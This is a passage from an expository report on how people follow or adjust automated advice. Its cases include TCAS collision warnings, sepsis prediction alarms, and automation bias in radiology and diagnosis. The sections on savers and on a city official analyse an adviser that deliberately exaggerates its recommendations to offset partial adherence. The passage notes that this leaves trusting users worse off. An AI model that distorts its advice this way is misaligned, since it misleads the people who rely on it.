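| 85% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Plan A is the better treatment, but recommending it is worse than recommending the alternative until adherence passes about 85%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that adherence to treatment for long-term illnesses can be as low as 50%.

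This reversal requires the two failure rates to differ. If a patient who ignores the advice carries on as before, with the same chance of recovery whichever plan the doctor recommended, then the better treatment is also the better advice at any level of adherence above zero. The problem arises when the advice changes the patient's situation before they abandon it. For example, a patient who stops a drug after two weeks is in a different position from one who never started it.

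Collision avoidance advice changes the situation as soon as it is issued, because the other crew receives matching advice. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev's descent would have missed the Boeing, but with TCAS the Tupolev descended into the path of the Boeing, whose crew was following the coordinated advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show more generally that combining human and machine decisions can produce worse results than either alone, and that even rare departures from the advice can make the result arbitrarily bad.

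They also show that an adviser who knows the adherence level and people's usual behaviour can calculate the best advice with standard methods, and that the result is never worse than leaving people to their usual behaviour. Both pieces of information may be hard to get, because a hospital or airline would have to record what people did with earlier advice, and adherence may change when the advice does. If a system recommended plan B because it predicted that patients would stop plan A, doctors might reasonably want to know that plan A was better for a patient who would stick to it.

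Departing from advice can also improve results. In one field study, workers in Alibaba's warehouses packed some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software had no information about which items could fold. In another, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, and profitability fell by nearly 6% on average, though overriding helped with newer products that had little sales history. A system designed for users who don't always follow its advice should therefore distinguish those who ignore good advice from those who have information it lacks.

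### Savers who follow about half the advice

People can also follow advice only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. The employees then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their choices. Their decisions affected a cash bonus.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two recommendations, both based on the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive recommendation put 30% into one of the two riskiest products, while GPT-4o's more cautious one put 5% there. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Of all participants, 81% changed something. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they made about half the suggested change. Adding a short explanation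 of the recommendation had no detectable effect.

Advice that nobody follows in full can still change how much risk people take. The riskier recommendation raised both expected returns and volatility, but did not detectably improve return relative to risk. The recommendation people received was partly arbitrary, because the two models gave different answers to the same question. Each model's own answers also varied. Over 100 runs, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o gave its most common portfolio 16 times. Both models are now old, but the main finding is about how people respond to advice, which newer models would not necessarily change.

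Some people kept their first choice because they wrongly believed it was better. After the task, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered a higher return at lower risk than the recommendation, but the researchers calculated that this was true for only 3%.

An adviser that expected savers to move only halfway toward its recommendation could exaggerate, recommending 60% in shares to move someone from 20% to 40%. This can correct the average, but the savers who trusted the advice most and followed it exactly would hold too much in shares, while those who ignored it would stay at 20%.

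### Advising someone who has a second adviser

The calculation is harder when the person may also consult another adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) considers an adviser who can predict what a person's own AI assistant will recommend, but not whether the person will ask it.

Suppose an adviser is helping a city official estimate how many road crews a storm will require, and the right number is 100. The official's first guess is 100, an AI assistant would suggest 70, and the official averages their own guess with all the advice they receive. If the official never consults the assistant, the adviser should recommend 100. If the official always does, the adviser should recommend 130, because the average of 100, 130 and 70 is 100. If there is a 50% chance that the official consults the assistant, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives a best recommendation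 of about 109. The official's final estimate is then too high without the assistant, at about 105, and too low with it, at about 93.

In their model, this unavoidable error disappears when the adviser knows whether the person will consult the assistant, so it is useful to ask. Their online experiment with 69 people supports the idea that people mix their sources, because participants who saw advice from two AI systems still gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. A simple form of exaggerated advice reduced participants' errors but did not remove them.

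Averaging at least gives the official a usable number, but two aircraft at the same altitude would stay level and collide if their pilots averaged "climb" and "descend". Pilots therefore need a rule about which source takes priority, and the BFU recommended putting TCAS first. This order also fits the available information, because in the last half-minute before a possible collision TCAS has more recent altitude data than the controller and coordinates with the other aircraft.

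### Advice withheld near the ground

Giving TCAS instructions priority does not help when TCAS issues none. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at low altitude near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory.

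In the version the BFU described, TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb, and can give only traffic advisories. Designers set these limits to avoid sudden manoeuvres close to the ground, where a landing aircraft has little room to descend. Other aircraft are often nearby for ordinary reasons, so more warnings there could also teach pilots to ignore them, as clinicians do with most hospital alerts. But the limits leave crews without instructions from TCAS in one of the places where traffic is densest.

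The NTSB put most of the blame on other factors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed a helicopter route to pass directly beneath an approach path to the airport, and had not acted on records of repeated close encounters. The controller was busy, and helicopters and airliners were using separate radio frequencies. As at Überlingen, overlapping transmissions blocked critical information.

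Better input could have given the jet's crew more time. Many aircraft broadcast their position through ADS-B, and other aircraft can receive it with equipment called ADS-B In. The NTSB found that a collision avoidance system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew to the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision.

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position, and ACAS X on new and existing airliners. It also recommended that traffic advisories include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, so that crews would hear more than "traffic, traffic". It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS X could safely give advice below the current altitude limits, and to require the change only if the study supports it.

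These systems would still depend on what other aircraft transmit, so the NTSB asked the Army to check at least once a year that its aircraft's transponders are broadcasting with the right settings and address. An airliner's pilots cannot check the transponder of a helicopter they have not yet seen.

The NTSB objected that the ALERT Act, one House bill considered in response, required certain aircraft only to carry equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals, not to use it.

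## Hospital sepsis alarms, where treatment changes the data

Hospital software that warns of sepsis, like a collision avoidance computer, receives some information about how people respond to it, because doctors order tests and drugs through the same electronic record that the software reads. A doctor's response is harder to recognise than a pilot's, which is easy to see in the altitude data. An order for antibiotics may mean that the doctor is acting on the alarm, or that the doctor suspected sepsis before the alarm went off.

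### Why hospitals want an early warning

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international treatment guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites a newer estimate of 21.4 million deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide.

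Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early, so delay may not cause the whole increase. Still, the SCCM/ESICM sepsis guideline's lead author, Hallie Prescott, told CHEST Physician that patients do better the faster doctors diagnose and treat them (*Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*). The guideline recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill patients at high risk, according to Guideline Central's *Mar 2026 SCCM/ESICM sepsis guideline spotlight* (2026).

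Many American hospitals screen with the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released in 2018. Its first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each entry x in the record by a weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Epic set the weights using past patients from three healthcare organisations. The software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

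### The first Epic model at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, after hundreds of hospitals had installed it. The paper measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the paper found 0.63.

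Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Most of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught received antibiotics promptly anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, whose treatment was late. They were about one in every 38 patients flagged.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore built a model of when clinicians recognise sepsis,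 which leaves out the cases they miss.

So many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts because most need no action. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this partly to the burden on staff and partly to the model itself.

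### Predictions before treatment began

An alert adds little if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the first Epic model performed before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. They counted as a sign any order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The data covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

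| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert gave doctors almost no information at the stage when they most needed help. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

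The first model's inputs included antibiotics, which helps explain the drop. Suppose a patient's entries add up to −4, which corresponds to a risk of 1.8%, and an order for antibiotics has a weight of 1.5. When a worried doctor places the order, the sum becomes −2.5 and the risk rises to 7.6%, although nothing about the patient has changed. The increase reflects only the doctor's own suspicion, but a doctor who does not know this may take the higher score as an independent second opinion.

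The AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, 0.61 for those made before fluids, and 0.53 for those made before the blood culture. Kamran and colleagues think blood cultures matter more than fluids because doctors tend to order them when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Reliance on orders was only one cause. The record contains less of everything early in a stay, and the median number of orders was 22 before treatment, against 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than the Epic model's. The test may have somewhat understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours before treatment to reach a high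 score, while many patients without sepsis had several days.

Two studies in emergency departments suggest that the alerts often came too late to change what doctors did. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes 21 patients with sepsis for whom doctors ordered antibiotics a median of five minutes before the score reached the alert threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero. However, at one hospital that used the model for screening, mortality among flagged patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%, although other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

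### When a successful alarm looks inaccurate

An alarm that does change treatment creates a different problem for anyone measuring its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. An alarm flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent sepsis in half of the 80, so the records show 40 cases among flagged patients and 20 among the rest.

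| | If nobody had acted on the alarm | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 780 of 800, or 97.5% | 780 of 800, or 97.5% |

The alarm prevented 40 of the cases it forecast, as its designers intended, so those forecasts did not come true. An auditor who had only the records would count four in five alerts as false. If the treatment had worked every time, sensitivity and positive predictive value would both have fallen to zero. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that hospitals may abandon useful models because of such scores. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow the advice, because a drop in measured accuracy is less worrying if adherence is high and patients are doing well.

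Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas that recover the true figures. Let c be the share of all patients in whom the alarm prevented sepsis, here 40 in 1,000, or 0.04. Then

true positive predictive value = recorded value + c / share flagged = 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.40

true sensitivity = 1 − recorded cases without an alert / (recorded cases + c) = 1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80

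with cases expressed as shares of all patients. The hard part is finding c, because the record does not mark the patients who would have become ill. A hospital has to estimate it from how much treatment increased after the alarm arrived and how well the treatment works. The second estimate is reliable only if the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can verify from the data. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit an alarm that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

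A hospital could avoid the estimate by hiding the alerts for a random sample of patients and checking the alarm's accuracy on them. This is harder to justify once staff depend on the alarm, because patients in the sample might be harmed.

Retraining can build the distortion into the next version of the model. In the example, a model retrained on the new records, in which only 20% of flagged patients developed sepsis, would give similar patients lower scores. Some of these patients would then fall below the alert threshold, and doctors would no longer give them early treatment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates may remove useful signals from a model.

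Measured accuracy can also be too high. Researchers commonly identify cases by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ dysfunction and suspected infection. They usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. If the software and the doctor both miss a real case, nobody places the orders and the case isn't counted.

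### The theory of performative prediction

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. The theory of performative prediction covers self-fulfilling forecasts as well as self-defeating ones.

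Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a model will meet come from a fixed source. Performative prediction drops that assumption and lets the distribution of cases, D(θ), depend on the model θ that is in use. The performative risk is then the model's average error on the cases it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

A hospital that minimised this error would not necessarily save the most patients. Suppose each patient in a group has a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat a share of the group equal to the forecast p. The group's average risk is then 0.4 − 0.2p, so the only accurate forecast is p = 1/3, and doctors treat a third of the patients. A forecast of 100% would be badly wrong, but doctors would treat everyone and the risk would fall to 20%.

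Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that an accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Alert thresholds break that condition because they make the outcome jump. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk of sepsis from 40% to 20%, and doctors treat only patients whose forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then leads to a risk of 20%, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 40%, so no single forecast is accurate. Forecasts could still be accurate on average if the software chose at random, with equal odds, between numbers just above and just below 30%, since 30% of patients would then develop sepsis. But half the patients would go untreated for no medical reason.

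Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however forecasts influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The second result matters more for a sepsis alarm, because the hospital installed the alarm to prevent sepsis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes wanting an accurate forecast from wanting a particular outcome.

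One option is to predict what would happen under each treatment. In the example, the software would report a 40% risk without early treatment and a 20% risk with it, and both figures would stay correct whatever the doctor did. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach when suitable data are available. Ideally, the data would come from randomised trials, because in ordinary records the treated patients were often sicker to begin with.

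### TREWS and the alerts that doctors confirmed

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm based on machine learning saves lives comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before anyone started antibiotics. By leaving out patients already on treatment, the researchers addressed one weakness of the early Epic studies.

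Researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Those patients also had less organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

However, nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, and hesitate when a patient has several illnesses with similar signs. A quick response may also reflect a well-staffed ward, where patients do better anyway.

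An invented example shows how large the effect of such differences could be. Suppose TREWS has no effect on any patient's risk of death. Of 200 patients, 100 have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm the alert for 70 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones.

| | Patients | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
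| Confirmed within three hours | 70 obvious, 40 confusing | 7 + 8 = 15 | 13.6% |
| Not confirmed in time | 30 obvious, 60 confusing | 3 + 12 = 15 | 16.7% |

The gap is about 3 points, nearly as large as the one in the study, even with no benefit from the alarm. Statistical adjustment would remove it only if the record showed which cases were confusing. If doctors instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could run the other way, and the study would have understated the benefit.

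The study compared patients whose alarms got a fast response with patients whose alarms got a slow one. Even a perfect adjustment for other differences between the groups would not show whether TREWS saves lives, because both groups had an alarm. To measure what the alarm adds, researchers need a comparison with similar patients who were treated without it. Summaries of the study often leave this out. Scientific American called it a trial whose results suggest that TREWS reduced mortality, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial that showed reduced mortality.

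### What randomised trials have found

Few studies of these alarms measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alarms, found that only three of 11 studies did. One of the three was a before-and-after study of the COMPOSER alarm. Sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after its introduction, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*.

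Randomised evidence suggests that alerts can speed up treatment. The review that describes TREWS reports on a trial with 598 patients in an American emergency department, where an alert went to the treating team and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

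The largest trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule with no machine learning. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes an alert based on qSOFA, a score that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. None of these is a doctor's order, so a decision to treat could not by itself trigger the alert. The researchers randomly chose the order in which 45 hospital wards would switch it on, five wards every two months. Before a ward switched it on, the software generated alerts but hid them from staff. The hidden alerts gave the researchers a comparison group and show how a hospital could measure an alarm's accuracy before anyone acts on it.

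In the SCREEN trial of 60,055 patients, screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15% in relative terms after adjustment (Solomon, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*). This is much stronger evidence than the comparison in the TREWS study. But alerts were active mostly in the later months of the trial, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* adds that wards may have influenced one another, and that screening came with more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread after antibiotic use.

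The 2026 guideline nevertheless advises hospitals to prefer other screening scores to qSOFA because qSOFA misses more cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*. A more sensitive score should catch more patients, but SCREEN does not show that it would save more lives. The benefit in SCREEN may have come largely from the response to the alerts. Each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

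In June 2026, Boussina, Allison and colleagues published *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial in which a language model read patient records and gave doctors quick feedback on their sepsis care. According to Clinical Trials Arena, compliance with the American standard for sepsis treatment was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. Despite the higher compliance, 30-day mortality was not significantly different, though a trial of 301 patients could have missed a modest effect.

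### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version of its model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. Some of these inputs still reflect what clinicians suspect.

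*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture lowered the new version's AUROC by no more than 0.03 at any site. When the new version correctly predicted sepsis, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. It therefore no longer depends mainly on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

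A warning that is early by the formal definition of sepsis may still not be early in doctors' judgment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warns an hour or two before a patient meets the definition could score well and still warn too late.

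False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version. The alerts are less accurate at predicting sepsis that is about to begin. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within 12 hours. The hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

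Published accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new model had an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each score counted separately. A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores, and a doctor has to decide what to do about the latest one.

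Missing data is still a problem in the first hour. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new model during that hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. The validation study excluded the 30% of Michigan patients with sepsis who met the definition in the first hour without a blood count. Faster laboratory results might help these patients more than a better model would.

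By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The validation study did not examine whether the new version saves lives. A randomised trial of another score, SEPSys, began in February 2026 and should collect its main results by December 2027, according to a registry entry on Syfrah. The trial's primary outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a high score.

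## Doctors who are shown wrong suggestions

A hospital that leaves the final decision to a doctor relies on the doctor to notice bad advice. Records from real wards are a poor test of whether doctors do notice it, because nobody knows at the time which alerts are false. Experimenters can instead plant errors and count how many the doctors catch.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

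| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between radiologists cannot explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but that the size of the effect in routine screening is still unknown. Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the grades in this experiment.

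The experiment also had no comparison with radiologists working alone, as the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how reliable a system must be before it does more good than harm. Let r be a reader's accuracy when the suggestion is right, w the accuracy when it is wrong, and u the accuracy without any suggestion. A system that is wrong in a share e of cases improves the reader's overall accuracy only if

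e < (r − u) / (r − w)

For the inexperienced group, r was 79.7% and w was 19.8%. If these radiologists would have graded 70% of cases correctly on their own, the system would help as long as it was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. If they would have graded 78% correctly, it would have to be wrong in fewer than 3%. These limits assume that people are as wary of a reliable system as of an unreliable one. They would probably trust a reliable system more and catch a smaller share of its errors.

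### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

Other experiments did measure unaided performance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). When the software marked a scan falsely, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected readers better here than in the mammogram study, though both studies included only a handful of experts.

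Software can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many software errors, but it suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

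The most informative baseline comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others it ran unseen, so the researchers could count how often doctors, on their own, reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant.

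When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and in 38.8% without it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Blaming the software for every match in the assisted consultations would overstate its influence about threefold.

The assistant also improved doctors' accuracy. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. Consultations took about 11% longer. The cases were deliberately hard, and doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, though they could at work. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

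### A language model with planted errors

A language model's wrong diagnoses read as fluently as its correct ones, so training doctors to question them is an obvious precaution. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a model's output critically.

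Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group could see the original recommendations, while the other could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who saw the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the altered advice scored 73.3%. Their top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The advice contained errors in only half of the altered group's cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the affected cases was roughly twice as large, at 23 percentage points for reasoning and 29 for diagnosis.

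Some of that gap may reflect help that the second group never received. If GPT-4o's original advice was useful, a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help. A third group without advice would have separated the two effects. The trial also included no untrained doctors, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it.

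*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy, while incorrect advice lowered it significantly below the baseline. Sánchez adds that this drop may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

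### Sepsis treatment advice that doctors adjusted

These experiments mostly record whether doctors followed the advice or not. Doctors choosing a treatment can also accept part of the advice, as the South Korean savers did with their portfolios. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a system that recommends how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

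The system finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Differences between patients that the records do not capture can distort this comparison, as in the TREWS study. On records from 6,928 patients, the recommendations appeared better overall than what the doctors had done. But the advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely.

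The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians, each randomly assigned to receive one of three kinds of advice. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice on screen | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
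| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The clearest result is that physicians did better with a single recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid. Those who saw a single recommendation also did far better than if they had always followed it, but that is a low standard, because physicians without advice reached 47.1%. Their improvement over physicians without advice could be due to chance.

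Physicians who saw the system's advice chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a plan one step away from the recommended one, against 25.5% of unaided physicians, though this difference could be due to chance. For example, if the system recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give less than a litre and no vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

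Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think a surprising recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me". A hospital that recorded only whether doctors followed each recommendation would count every adjusted plan as a rejection and miss this influence. Adjustment also works only when a better answer is close to the recommended one, as it can be with a dose. A doctor usually cannot reach the right diagnosis by slightly changing a wrong one.

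### Large trials in which advice helped

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm from bad advice, but not how often it occurs. Trials in routine care measure the effect of good and bad advice together, and some have had very favourable results. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marks possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

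Results for open-ended diagnosis are weaker. When 50 American doctors worked through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible for false marks, but it doesn't apply to cancers that the software fails to mark, because the reader has no particular spot to check.

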